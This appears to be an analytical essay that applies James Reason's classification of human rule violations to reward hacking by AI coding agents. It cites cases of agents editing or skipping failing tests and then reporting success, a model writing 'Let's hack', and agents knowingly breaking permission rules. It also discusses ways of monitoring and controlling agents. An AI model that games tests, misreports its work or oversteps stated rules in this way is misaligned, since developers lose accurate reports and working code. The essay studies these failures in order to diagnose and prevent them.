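# Routine and Optimizing Violations as a Model for Habitual Reward Hacking

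## Errors, violations, sabotage and reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the task as its designers intended. In the study of industrial accidents, a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule by someone who intends no harm, as when a technician skips an electrical isolation to get the job done. Whether the concept of violations helps explain reward hacking is an open question.

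The clearest case comes from coding. A programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) to fix a faulty function. The project has unit tests, which are short programs that call the function and check its answers, and one of them fails. The agent changes the expected answer in that test to whatever the faulty function returns, then reports that all tests pass.

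Agents cheat even when told not to. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They altered the tests for existing problems to contradict the written specification; in one, the correct count was two but the altered test required three. They told agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any test that looked wrong. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, still passed 54% of one set of tasks by cheating. The Claude models in the study cheated mostly by editing the tests.

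The same changed line could result from several kinds of failure. The agent may have written to the wrong file, lost track of the ban on editing tests during a long session, or misread the instructions and thought the test was one of the things it was supposed to repair. It may have been aware of the ban and edited the test anyway because that was the way to finish. Or it may have been trying to get a faulty function into the product.

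### Two questions about a broken rule

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. If the action did not go as planned, the error was a slip or a lapse. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip, a failure of execution. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse, a failure of memory. If the action went as planned but the plan could not reach its goal, the error was a mistake. A junior doctor who gives the standard dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted one, has made a mistake but, like the physician and the nurse, did not set out to break a rule.

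In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent" deviations from procedures, rules and regulations. The violator means to break the rule but not to cause the bad outcome that sometimes follows. When someone breaks a rule in order to do damage, Reason calls it malicious circumvention, or sabotage. Errors, violations and sabotage therefore differ in whether the person meant to break the rule and whether they meant to do damage.

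| | Did the actor mean to depart from the rule? | Did the actor mean to cause harm? | The edited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | No | The agent misreads its instructions and "repairs" the test |
| Violation | Yes | No | The agent edits the test to finish, despite the ban |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | The agent edits the test so that a defect reaches users |

Sources differ on where to draw the line between errors and violations. In *Bending The Rules*, a paper on rule-breaking in the oil and gas industry, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues treat violation as one of four forms of human error, alongside slips, lapses and mistakes. They also list "unintentional violations" by people who do not know the rule, though they acknowledge that the strict definition requires intent, which would make breaking a rule out of ignorance an error.

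### Why Chernobyl called for a separate category

Reason dates his interest in violations to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. The operators were trying to run repeated tests of a voltage generator, a safety device meant to drive the emergency cooling pumps for the two or three minutes between a loss of outside power and the diesel generators taking over. Some of what went wrong was ordinary error, such as mistakes by the experiment's planners and one operator's slip that let the reactor's power fall too low. But in the last half hour, the operators deliberately shut down one safety system after another to keep the test going. A theory of slips and lapses cannot explain those shutdowns, and they were not sabotage, because nobody there wanted an explosion.

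Hudson and colleagues count seven human actions that led directly to the accident and classify five of them as deliberate departures from written rules and instructions. They take the count from Reason's 1987 article, so it reflects an early interpretation of the disaster.

The operators broke the rules deliberately, but they seem not to have understood the basic physics of the reactor and so misjudged the consequences. Reason calls this a "misvention", a mistaken circumvention, and it shows that a single act can be a violation and also contain an error. He also argues that the job trapped the operators into breaking rules. The test plan itself called for disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, and the operators could not have run the repeated tests for the engineers from Moscow without further breaches. He advises looking beyond the people on the spot to the weaknesses of the system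 that set them the task.

### How a model comes to game its score

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many tasks. The grader can be a program (such as a set of unit tests), another model, or a person.

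Graders of every kind mostly score a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the developers care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the research institute MIRI, gives the usual examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Where the proxy and the real aim differ, training strengthens whatever behavior scores well on the proxy.

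Early cases were simple. Rogero retells one in which a model steering a boat in a virtual race went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the course. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm could earn it by flipping the block over. Reward hacking can also affect a language model's style. According to Rogero, OpenAI built a grading model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the grader happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models brought up goblins, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models.

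All three are reward hacking, but none is a violation. The boat's task included no rule against circling, so the boat broke no rule. If anyone erred, it was the designers, because their reward was a plan that could not reach its goal, which Reason calls a mistake. The comparison with violations can therefore apply only to the part of reward hacking where a rule or instruction is in force and the model has access to it. That part has grown much larger with language models, because developers can give them instructions in words. Rogero reports that many of the hacks of 2026 look deliberate and premeditated.

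Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This provides a new kind of evidence, which was not available for the boat. Rogero reproduces several passages that OpenAI's models wrote during training. In one, the model's program keeps running out of time on the tests. The model works out that it could report success on an empty input without running anything, and concludes, "Let's hack." However, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

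### What hangs on the diagnosis

In workplaces, the remedy depends on the type of failure. Hudson and colleagues recommend better-designed controls and less haste to prevent slips, added checks to prevent lapses, and training and supervision to prevent mistakes. These measures don't prevent violations, because safety systems rely on people following procedures and the violator has already chosen not to. Hudson and colleagues set sabotage aside altogether as criminal activity.

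In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety. They separate "mistakes", where the system causes harm without realizing it, from "misalignment", where it takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend, and have no category between the two. For mistakes, they rely on ordinary safety engineering such as testing. For misalignment, they try to train the fault out, and in case that fails they treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a learned "instinctive" bias and harm that the model doesn't try to hide. An agent that edits a test despite seeing that this is banned would therefore share a category with one that plots against its developer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they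 drew them according to the defenses each calls for. The practical question is whether a habitual test-editor and a plotter call for the same defenses.

The case for a category between error and sabotage begins with Reason's remark that each time a violation benefits the person who commits it, a repeat becomes more likely, until the shortcut is part of routine skill. He was writing about people, but this is close to a description of reinforcement learning. If the comparison holds, an investigator who finds an edited test should closely examine the task, the grader and the instructions before looking for a hostile aim, and the developer should change what training rewards. If it doesn't hold, the same advice could do damage, either by excusing something worse than corner-cutting or by changing incentives when the model had only misread its instructions. Is reward hacking error, corner-cutting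 or malice, and what evidence would distinguish them?

"Corner-cutting" also needs examining, because for Reason it means taking the path of least effort, and in at least one test, agents that broke a rule did not usually finish in fewer steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents long tasks as advocates for patients. Runs that reached every required outcome but broke a permission rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that kept the rules. Part of that gap reflects which models and tasks fell into each group. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task shrinks it to about six steps, but the rule-breaking run was still the shorter one in only 33% of 75 pairs.

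### What "intended" means for a model

Both questions in the table are about what the actor meant, so applying them to a model requires a definition of "intended" that observers can check. One workable definition is that a model's departure from a rule is intended if its behavior tracks the rule and departs from it anyway. Behavior tracks a rule if it changes when the rule changes, in ways that ignorance or chance would not produce. This definition makes no claim about what, if anything, the model experiences.

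*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment that shows tracking clearly. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation requiring environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt presented the regulation simply as a command, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so 34% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B complied every time in both conditions, so the effect is not universal. A model that had overlooked the regulation would not respond to the size of the fine, and in 96% of the more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning.

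*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on office assignments that no agent could complete in full without breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a payment that still lacked a signature. The software running each agent pressed it to continue until the work was done. Agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it was in an internal document, but in only 8.5% when the user stated it in the request. Ignorance explains almost none of the document cases, since in 98.3% of those violations the rule had appeared in the agent's input before it first used a work tool. In a sample that a separate model judged, 87 of 98 violators had also written the rule down before acting.

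That last figure is stronger evidence of intent than the fact that an agent saw the rule. An agent can read a rule early in a long run and forget it a hundred steps later, which would be a lapse. In *BABA-Bench*, agents opened the guidance on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs and still often failed to obtain it, but that result alone cannot distinguish lapses from violations. Forgetting is a much less likely explanation when an agent restates the rule, gives a reason for overriding it and then acts against it. Neither Okamoto and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues were studying reward hacking, since their agents broke rules to save money or finish a job and had no grader to fool. They do establish that intended departures, in this modest sense, occur and that researchers can measure them.

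Intended harm can be interpreted in a similar way. A saboteur's behavior is aimed at causing damage, so a saboteur would pass over an equally easy, harmless route to the same score, while a violator would not.

### Existing ways of sorting AI failures

No published study appears to sort AI reward hacks by Reason's categories, so the comparison must draw on separate literatures on accidents, learning and model behavior. Several schemes come close. *OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's categories, but to help machines interpret what people do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure, but defines them by where the interaction between person and agent broke down. Ezell and colleagues borrow directly from accident investigation, but classify both an agent that overlooks an input and an agent that manipulates a customer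 as "cognitive errors".

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and on what it did to avoid detection. The first scale comes close to measuring whether the departure was intended. The second measures concealment, which is different from intent to harm. A worker who hides a skipped check is usually protecting himself, and similar concealment by an agent would not by itself show sabotage.

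The closest wording to the distinction between violations and errors comes from *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of models on aircraft emergencies. It reviewed 557 failed attempts and put "reasoned deviation" from the aircraft's handbook in a separate category from missed steps and misread instruments. But in its example, a model restoring electrical power leaves the standby battery off, saying that this belonged to the electrical-fire procedure. The model applied a rule to a situation the rule did not cover, which James Reason would call a mistake, not a violation. A stated reason is evidence of a violation only when it shows that the model was aware of the correct rule.

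## Reason's four kinds of violation and how to tell them apart

The remedy for a deliberate rule violation usually depends on why the person broke the rule, so establishing intent is not enough to choose one. One technician skips a pressure check because it is tedious, another because the gauge is missing. Both have committed a violation, but supplying a gauge would prevent only the second. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason distinguishes routine, optimizing, situational and exceptional violations.

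### The four kinds

Reason links these kinds of violation to three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill-based level, people carry out practised movements with little conscious attention. He points out that a skilled tradesperson doesn't need a written procedure for using a screwdriver. At the rule-based level, people recognize a familiar sort of problem and apply a procedure to it. At the knowledge-based level, the circumstances are new or unusual, and people have to work out what to do.

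Routine violations belong to the skill-based level. People take the path of least effort between two points in a task so regularly that it becomes the normal way of working. Reason compares this to a city park where a landscape architect laid out walks, but people hurrying from the bus stop to the underground station have worn muddy tracks across the grass. Such shortcuts are more likely when procedures are clumsy or the environment is indifferent, meaning that it rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson and colleagues add that a routine violation can become so automatic that people no longer feel they are breaking a rule, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a violation as deliberate.

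Optimizing violations are also common at the skill-based level. A driver's functional goal is to get from one place to another, but he may also enjoy the speed or indulge his aggression. Mariners on a dull voyage sometimes sail too close to an approaching ship to show off their handling, which Reason says has contributed to several collisions. He uses the label to acknowledge that people pursue several goals at once, some unrelated to the task, but he does not regard optimizing violations as a fully separate type.

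Situational violations arise at the rule-based level, and Reason attributes them to the way rulebooks grow. After an accident, managers amend the procedures, usually to prohibit actions that contributed to it. Over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks, but the range the job requires may not. Reason gives the example of British Rail's shunters, who coupled wagons together. The rules prohibited them from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But sometimes the connecting shackle was too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended, so the shunter had to be between the wagons as they met, to attach it while the buffers were compressed. Shunters died this way every year. Reason notes that the violation alone need not hurt anyone, and that the fatal step is often an error made while violating.

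Exceptional violations occur at the knowledge-based level. In one example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit filled with hydrogen sulphide and collapses. The other was trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in and collapses too. Reason says this has happened several times and that people have died. He puts most of the Chernobyl operators' last actions in the same category.

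Hudson and colleagues match three of the kinds to faults in the rulebook. Routine violations go with poor procedures that people ignore, situational violations with special cases that the procedures cover badly, and exceptional violations with situations that no procedure covers. The match is only rough, since the rescuer at the pit had a good procedure but had never faced the situation for real.

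### How a necessary shortcut becomes the usual one

A violation can change kind while the act stays the same. A shunter who first stood between the wagons because a shackle was too short may notice that coupling them this way is also easier. According to Reason, people commonly break a rule because the job demands it, find that they prefer the new way, and absorb it into their habitual skills. If the railway then replaced every short shackle, some shunters would presumably still stand between the wagons, and the situational violation would have become a routine one.

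*Meeting Expectations* (Hudson, Vuijk and colleagues, 2008), a later paper on the oil and gas industry, describes a similar drift across a workforce. Each time people ignore a bad procedure, further rule-breaking becomes easier, and even naturally compliant workers can lose their sense of where the limits are. The paper usually favors fixing the procedure rather than the worker. This remedy is most convincing before the habit has formed, because a shunter who has come to prefer the shortcut has a reason to keep using it even once the shackles are long enough.

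The same overlap appears when researchers sort real cases. Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, interviewed 24 pharmacy staff and sorted 31 violations into Reason's four kinds. In one, staff did not accurately measure the water for making up antibiotics. The paper's table of examples lists this as routine, but the dispenser who described it blamed a noisy, crowded shop, a sick child and an upset mother, and Jones and colleagues themselves attribute it to situational factors. The violation may well have been both routine and situational.

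In *Meeting Expectations*, Hudson and colleagues treat the overlap between categories as a fault in the scheme. "Routine" describes how regularly a violation happens, whereas the other labels describe why it happens, so a routine violation can also be situational or optimizing. They suggest treating regularity separately and asking whether one person or many people have the habit.

Vietnam Airlines' *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour* applies that last distinction. If a significant proportion of people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, the airline calls the violation "group routine" and the whole team gets coaching. If the employee has a history of disregarding rules in general, the airline calls the violation "personal routine" and prescribes formal discipline.

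The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) takes the opposite approach. Military investigators first decide whether an unsafe act was an error or a "known deviation". For a known deviation, they must then choose one of three codes: a work-around, a routine or widespread deviation, or an extreme lack of discipline. A work-around that commanders have long accepted could fit either of the first two codes, so choosing one leaves out information the investigator has. The codes apply only when nobody intended the bad outcome, so they exclude sabotage, as Reason does.

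### Twelve varieties of rule-related behavior

The four kinds leave out whether the rule was any good. In a broader scheme, Reason considers whether a good rule, a bad rule or no rule covered the task, whether the person followed it, and whether the person found this psychologically rewarding, meaning that it satisfied their own goals. He also allows for ill will. Ten of the resulting varieties involve a rule:

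| What the person does | Good rule | Bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it and finds this rewarding | Correct and rewarding compliance | Incorrect but rewarding compliance |
| Follows it without reward | Correct but unrewarding compliance | Mistaken compliance |
| Breaks it and finds this rewarding | Incorrect but rewarding violation | Correct violation |
| Breaks it without reward | Mistaken circumvention | Correct but unrewarding violation |
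| Acts with ill will | Malicious circumvention: breaks it to do damage | Malicious compliance: follows it to cause disruption |

The other two are correct and mistaken improvisation, where no rule exists. The boat that circled for power-ups would belong here, if anywhere.

The incorrect but rewarding violation is the variety closest to what a corner-cutting agent does. Reason calls these violations dangerous because they are habit-forming, and he thinks the habit matters more than any single act. Driving at 100 miles an hour need not be hazardous in itself, but a driver who does it regularly becomes overconfident about judging speed and distance, and one misjudgment at that speed can kill. Reason offers no measurements of how such habits form, so his claim is a hypothesis even for people, let alone for models.

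The column for bad rules shows why Reason does not treat compliance as good in itself. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and escaped by rope and ladder. Reason calls this a correct violation because the divers perceived the danger accurately, though he concedes that military commanders' violations are usually judged by the result of the battle.

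Malicious compliance is unusual because the person breaks no rule. British train crews in dispute with their managers would "work to rule", taking every break that they were due but normally did not claim. By the end of the day, trains were scattered around the country and the timetable had collapsed. The crews endangered nobody, and Reason clearly distinguishes this from sabotage because they aimed to cause disruption rather than damage. An AI agent could in principle do something similar by following a plainly wrong instruction to the letter. A log of broken rules would not reveal it. Literal obedience would not prove ill will either, because an agent that failed to notice the instruction was wrong would behave the same way.

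### What "optimizing" means

Reason treats the driver's thrill and the mariner's display as typical of optimizing violations. A coding agent has no obvious counterpart to either. The category would have to be wider than he made it to cover an agent that pursues a high score.

Other researchers have widened the category of optimizing violations. In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson and colleagues begin with the desire to impress or to relieve boredom, but they also include staff who test the system's safety boundaries and may be looking for ways to improve production. They expect such violations where work is monotonous, or where the rules seem too restrictive or out of date. Jones and colleagues define the category by a motive to "optimise the work situation". One of their cases involves no thrill and little improvement. An area manager told a pharmacist not to report a mistake with a controlled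 drug, because the report meant considerable paperwork and the patient had come to no harm.

By 2008, Hudson and colleagues had decided that optimizing violations have different motives that call for different responses, so *Meeting Expectations* splits the category in two. A violation for company benefit is a shortcut by someone who believes it is what their superiors really want, such as an experienced worker who keeps production running when the procedure requires a shutdown. A violation for personal benefit serves only the individual, such as by getting them home early or saving them physical effort. The split moves least effort, which Reason put at the center of routine violations, into the optimizing category. Hudson and colleagues also reclassify the shunters, whom Reason uses to illustrate situational violations. They cite research on shunters who were mostly trying to get the job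 done, and count this as company benefit.

Only the wider sense fits score-seeking, and only imperfectly. The staff in *Bending The Rules* who look for better production want more actual output. An agent that disables a failing test delivers no more working software, only a better-looking result. This could count as company benefit if the agent is guessing that the user mainly wants to see the tests pass, or as personal benefit if the agent is aiming for the score itself. An agent trying to please the user might still hide what it did. Hudson and colleagues observe that violators usually keep quiet, even when they are only getting the job done, because the rules forbid what they are doing.

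"Optimize" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, which has nothing to do with motive. To optimize a model is to adjust the numbers inside it to improve some measured quantity, such as a score. Researchers also use the word loosely for work guided by feedback. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of agents on long programming projects, describes agents as "optimized against" the tests they can see. Optimization in these senses produces honest work as well as cheating, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out for training. It could also produce a routine violation in a trained model, so a violation is not an optimizing one just because optimization produced it.

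A rival classification, designed for airline and other pilots, does not use the word "optimizing". Its developers measured how similar people judged various causes of violations to be, used three statistical methods to look for structure in the judgments, and arrived at four categories of intent. An "improvement" violation is meant to increase safety or production, a "malevolent" one to cause harm or reduce production, an "indolent" one to make the operator's work easier, and a "hedonic" one to provide excitement.

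Aviation experts then applied these categories to six accident reports. Their agreement was 0.82 on free-marginal kappa, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is complete agreement. If P is the proportion of pairs of judgments that match and k is the number of categories, then kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k). With four categories, 0.82 means that about 86% or 87% of the pairs matched. This is high, but six reports are a small sample, and the experts could agree and still be wrong about what the pilots intended.

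Hudson and colleagues report that before training, people using their scheme identified the type of behavior correctly less than half the time. They mistook many errors for violations and judged a wide range of violations to be reckless. About 20 minutes of training raised their accuracy to more than 85%. The mistakes in that study tended towards the harsher diagnosis, and people who read agents' logs may well make the same ones.

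The pilot categories correspond fairly well to Reason's. Indolent violations resemble his routine violations, hedonic violations resemble his optimizing violations, and improvement violations resemble optimizing violations in the wider sense. Situational and exceptional violations have no counterpart because they describe circumstances rather than intentions. A score-seeking agent is still hard to classify because it improves neither safety nor production, it may not be saving itself any work, and a good score is not obviously a sensation.

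### A disabled test

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that calculates shipping charges. Under the project's instructions, the agent must not change or disable tests, and must stop and report any test it cannot pass. One test fails. The agent adds a skip marker, a line that makes the testing program ignore that test, and reports that everything passes.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this act "test-oracle tampering", a category that also includes changes to expected outputs. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts test manipulation as hacking whatever the outcome. Classifying by the act makes counting easier, but it can't distinguish the rows below, because the act looks the same in all of them.

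| Diagnosis | Circumstances | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent means to skip a scratch test of its own and marks the project's test instead (slip). Or it skips the test briefly to check something else and forgets to restore it (lapse). Or it wrongly concludes that the instructions allow it to retire this test (mistake). | A timely reminder or a clearer instruction almost eliminates the behavior. The agent restores the test when someone points out the change. |
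| Routine violation | The agent could repair the function, but it skips failing tests as a matter of course. | The shortcut recurs across projects, on easy repairs as well as hard ones, and survives reminders. |
| Optimizing violation, in the wider sense | The agent could report the failure, but skipping the test produces a perfect result. | The behavior becomes more common when a score is at stake, and less common when the grader counts skipped tests as failures. |
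| Situational violation | The test needs a database that the agent cannot reach, and the software running the agent will not let it finish while a test fails. | The behavior stops when someone connects the database or gives the agent a working way to stop. |
| Exceptional violation | The test unexpectedly starts deleting real customers' orders, and the agent disables it at once. | The behavior appears only in the emergency. A prompt report of it would support a benign reading. |
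| Sabotage | The test would catch a fault that the agent is trying to get into the product. | The agent disables this test even when a harmless route would earn the same score, and still does so when no score is at stake. |

A single log is rarely enough to identify the kind of violation. But developers can put an agent back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing, which accident investigators cannot do with a worker. If connecting the database stops the behavior, the violation was situational. If the agent still skips tests that it could now pass, the violation looks routine, like that of a shunter who still stands between the wagons after the railway has fixed the shackles.

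Reminders help to separate errors from violations, though the results may be mixed. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software projects made their own replacements for missing dependencies, the outside packages a program needs to run. In some cases the tests passed only because of the replacement. Telling the agents not to do this reduced it but did not prevent it. The improvement suggests that some agents had not known, or had lost track of, what the developers wanted. But other agents broke rules they had just quoted, which ignorance or forgetting can't explain. The samples were too small for the proportions to mean much, but the same behavior can evidently have more than one cause.

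An agent's written reasoning is harder to interpret when it disables the test without mentioning the rule. The agent may have forgotten the rule, or the shortcut may have become automatic, as Hudson and colleagues say routine violations do in people. Looking only for explicit plans to cheat would therefore miss the most habitual violations. A reminder immediately before the act is a better check, because it should prevent forgetting but have much less effect on a habit.

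An agent may openly break a constraint without affecting its score. In one case in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent acknowledges a constraint and then writes into the project's test folder anyway. The file it creates is new, however, and its name suggests a test for reproducing the bug, which might not affect the score. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, allows for this by excluding skip markers in scratch tests from its hacking detector. It also separates hacking from failures caused by limited ability, lack of time or a badly formatted submission. An investigator should check that a disabled test counted toward the score before asking why the agent disabled it.

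Safety managers often use the substitution test that appears in Vietnam Airlines' scheme, in which they consider whether comparable people would have done the same. If they would, the fault probably lies in the system. The equivalent for an agent is to give the same task to other models, but the result is weaker evidence than it is with people, because models trained in similar ways could share a bad habit. If five models all disable a test in the task, the cause could be the task or their shared training. Changing the task distinguishes these causes better than changing the model.

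More runs won't resolve some ambiguous cases, such as the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks. Vietnam Airlines defines a situational violation as one where the job cannot be done within the rules and the employee does it anyway "instead of stopping". The agents that cheated fit that description, but they were free to stop and report the bad test, so one could equally call the cheating an optimizing violation aimed at passing. The classification depends on whether the job was to pass the tests or to deal honestly with the request.

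### Where the comparison fits badly

Reason explains violations by what people get out of them. He weighs benefits such as easier work, saved time, excitement and looking macho against drawbacks such as injury, punishment and the disapproval of friends. Few of these apply to a coding agent, which gains no free time and feels no physical strain. *SpecBench* uses "the path of least resistance" to describe an agent writing code that passes the tests without doing what the developer wanted. This differs from Reason's path of least effort because some agents in that study memorized the tests in lookup tables, which need not be less work than an honest solution.

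The benefit of a shortcut is probably the reward in training. There is usually no reward when a customer uses the finished product, so the benefit may lie entirely in the past. Some hacks may not earn a reward even in training. *FrogNano* has a category for agents that weaken a test the grader will use, and labels it "ineffective", presumably because the grader runs its own copy of the test. An agent that does this may not know that the edit is useless. Or it may be repeating something that was rewarded elsewhere, which would be much closer to a worker's habit than to weighing pros and cons.

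It is also doubtful that Reason's three levels apply to models. The levels describe how much conscious attention a person gives to an action, and the length of a model's written reasoning doesn't measure that. In their scheme for AI incidents, Ezell and colleagues sensibly define an agent's "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in its output or behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do. The diagnoses in the table can likewise be read as predictions about when the behavior will appear and when it will stop.

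Unstated rules are harder to handle in practice. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of research on workplaces, defines rule-breaking as the intentional violation of an explicit policy. In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson and colleagues allow that departures from good practice may count even when nobody has formally set down the practice. Many coding tasks contain no instruction about tests beyond a request to make them pass. An agent that disables a test in such a task has broken no rule under the explicit definition. Its action is a violation under the broader definition, because most programmers would recognize the norm, but the investigator then has to show that the agent's behavior tracks the norm too.

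The choice of definition could change a study's results. The experiment on escalation channels gave agents in two conditions a policy against modifying, deleting or narrowing tests. Reading the tests did not count as hacking because the policy did not prohibit it. If an agent with the policy and an agent without it made the same edit, both would be reward hacking by the study's definition, but only the agent with the policy would clearly have committed a violation.

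## How reinforcement can turn a shortcut into a habit

Reason believed that violations are habit-forming when they are rewarding, but he had no measurements to support this. Experimental psychologists used rats to develop a test for habit. They make the result of an action worthless and see whether the animal stops, as it would if it were acting for the result. If it continues, the action is a habit, meaning that a familiar situation triggers it even when the animal no longer wants the result.

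An AI agent that edits tests to raise its score should quickly stop once the edits no longer raise it, but an agent that edits them out of habit would continue until further training weakened the habit.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. The two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. The rats had evidently learned which food the lever produced.

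The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, a rat could have tasted the food, disliked it and learned during the test not to press. Without food, a rat could press less only by combining what it already knew, that pressing brought this food and that the food was now unpleasant.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food, but extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

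A related test keeps the reward equally attractive but changes its link to the action. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of this test, called contingency degradation, in which responding prevents the reward. Drummond and Niv (2024) relate both tests to an old dispute. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought animals learn what an action leads to, so their behavior should change in either test. Edward Thorndike thought reward simply strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the behavior should persist until new experience weakens that link.

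Both tests have counterparts for a coding agent. A developer can devalue the outcome by convincing the agent that its score doesn't matter. The developer can also have the grader restore the code's original tests before scoring, so that the score still matters but editing a test no longer raises it. Most repairs to a grader are of this second kind.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

The evidence that repetition creates habits is much weaker for people than for rats. De Wit and colleagues tried to show the effect in people in five experiments and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the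 pedal for the disconnected wrist. In two of the other experiments, de Wit and colleagues tried to repeat the only published study that had found the effect in people. In that study, people who had trained for three days kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of the habits reported in such experiments were ordinary goal-directed actions, since someone who is full may still want a snack to take home. They therefore used money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. About two-thirds of the 107 participants clearly adjusted their behavior, and extra training did not make them less likely to do so. Those who adjusted least tended to still find the devalued outcome fairly attractive.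 Participants who had misunderstood the instructions were also more likely to look habitual.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. In other experiments they review, well-practised responses took over when people had to react quickly, but not when they had longer to prepare. Human habits may therefore be real but easy to override. A technician who routinely skips an electrical isolation might stop if given a good reason and a minute to think, then skip it again when in a hurry. This is compatible with Reason's account of routine violations, though the habit would be less rigid than his image of a worn path suggests.

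### Two ways of valuing an action

Computer scientists divide reinforcement learning into model-based and model-free methods. The "model" here is a map of which actions lead to which results, not a language model. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) use this division in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* to explain why rats sometimes respond to devaluation and sometimes don't.

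A model-based method calculates an action's value by looking ahead to its consequences. For a rat, pressing a lever delivers food to a tray, entering the tray obtains the food, and the food is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1. If the food becomes worthless, the same calculation gives 0 and the rat stops pressing. A model-free method stores only the value learned from past experience, "pressing is worth 1", without recording what the pressing was for. Daw and colleagues call this caching. When the food loses its value, the cached number stays at 1 until the rat presses again and gets a disappointing result.

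The quantity that both methods estimate is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows. The sum is over all possible next situations, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. At the end of the sequence, the value is the probability of a reward. An agent that looks ahead computes this sum when it chooses, while an agent that caches looks up a stored estimate of Q.

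Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience, but every extra step adds inaccuracy. Caching needs far more experience but then takes almost no effort. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their simulations, looking ahead controlled the lever press early in training and caching controlled it later. Looking ahead kept control of the last step before the reward, and of a task in which two actions led to two different foods. Experiments with rats show a similar pattern, though there is less evidence about the last step. Rats with damage to a brain region associated with habit stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, which suggests that the two systems are physically separate.

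If this theory applied to coding agents, a hack would be more likely to be habitual if the agent had performed it very often, always for the same kind of score and several steps before the score arrived. The agent would be more likely to look ahead in tasks with many options and many possible results. Coding work has both sets of features, so the theory doesn't settle whether an agent's hacks would be habitual.

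Language models also complicate the comparison with rats, because a model-free training method can produce a model that plans. Developers usually train language models with such methods, which strengthen whatever scored well without building a map of the task. But the trained model can still look ahead, for instance by working through the consequences of an edit in its chain of thought.

### A toy model of a spreading hack

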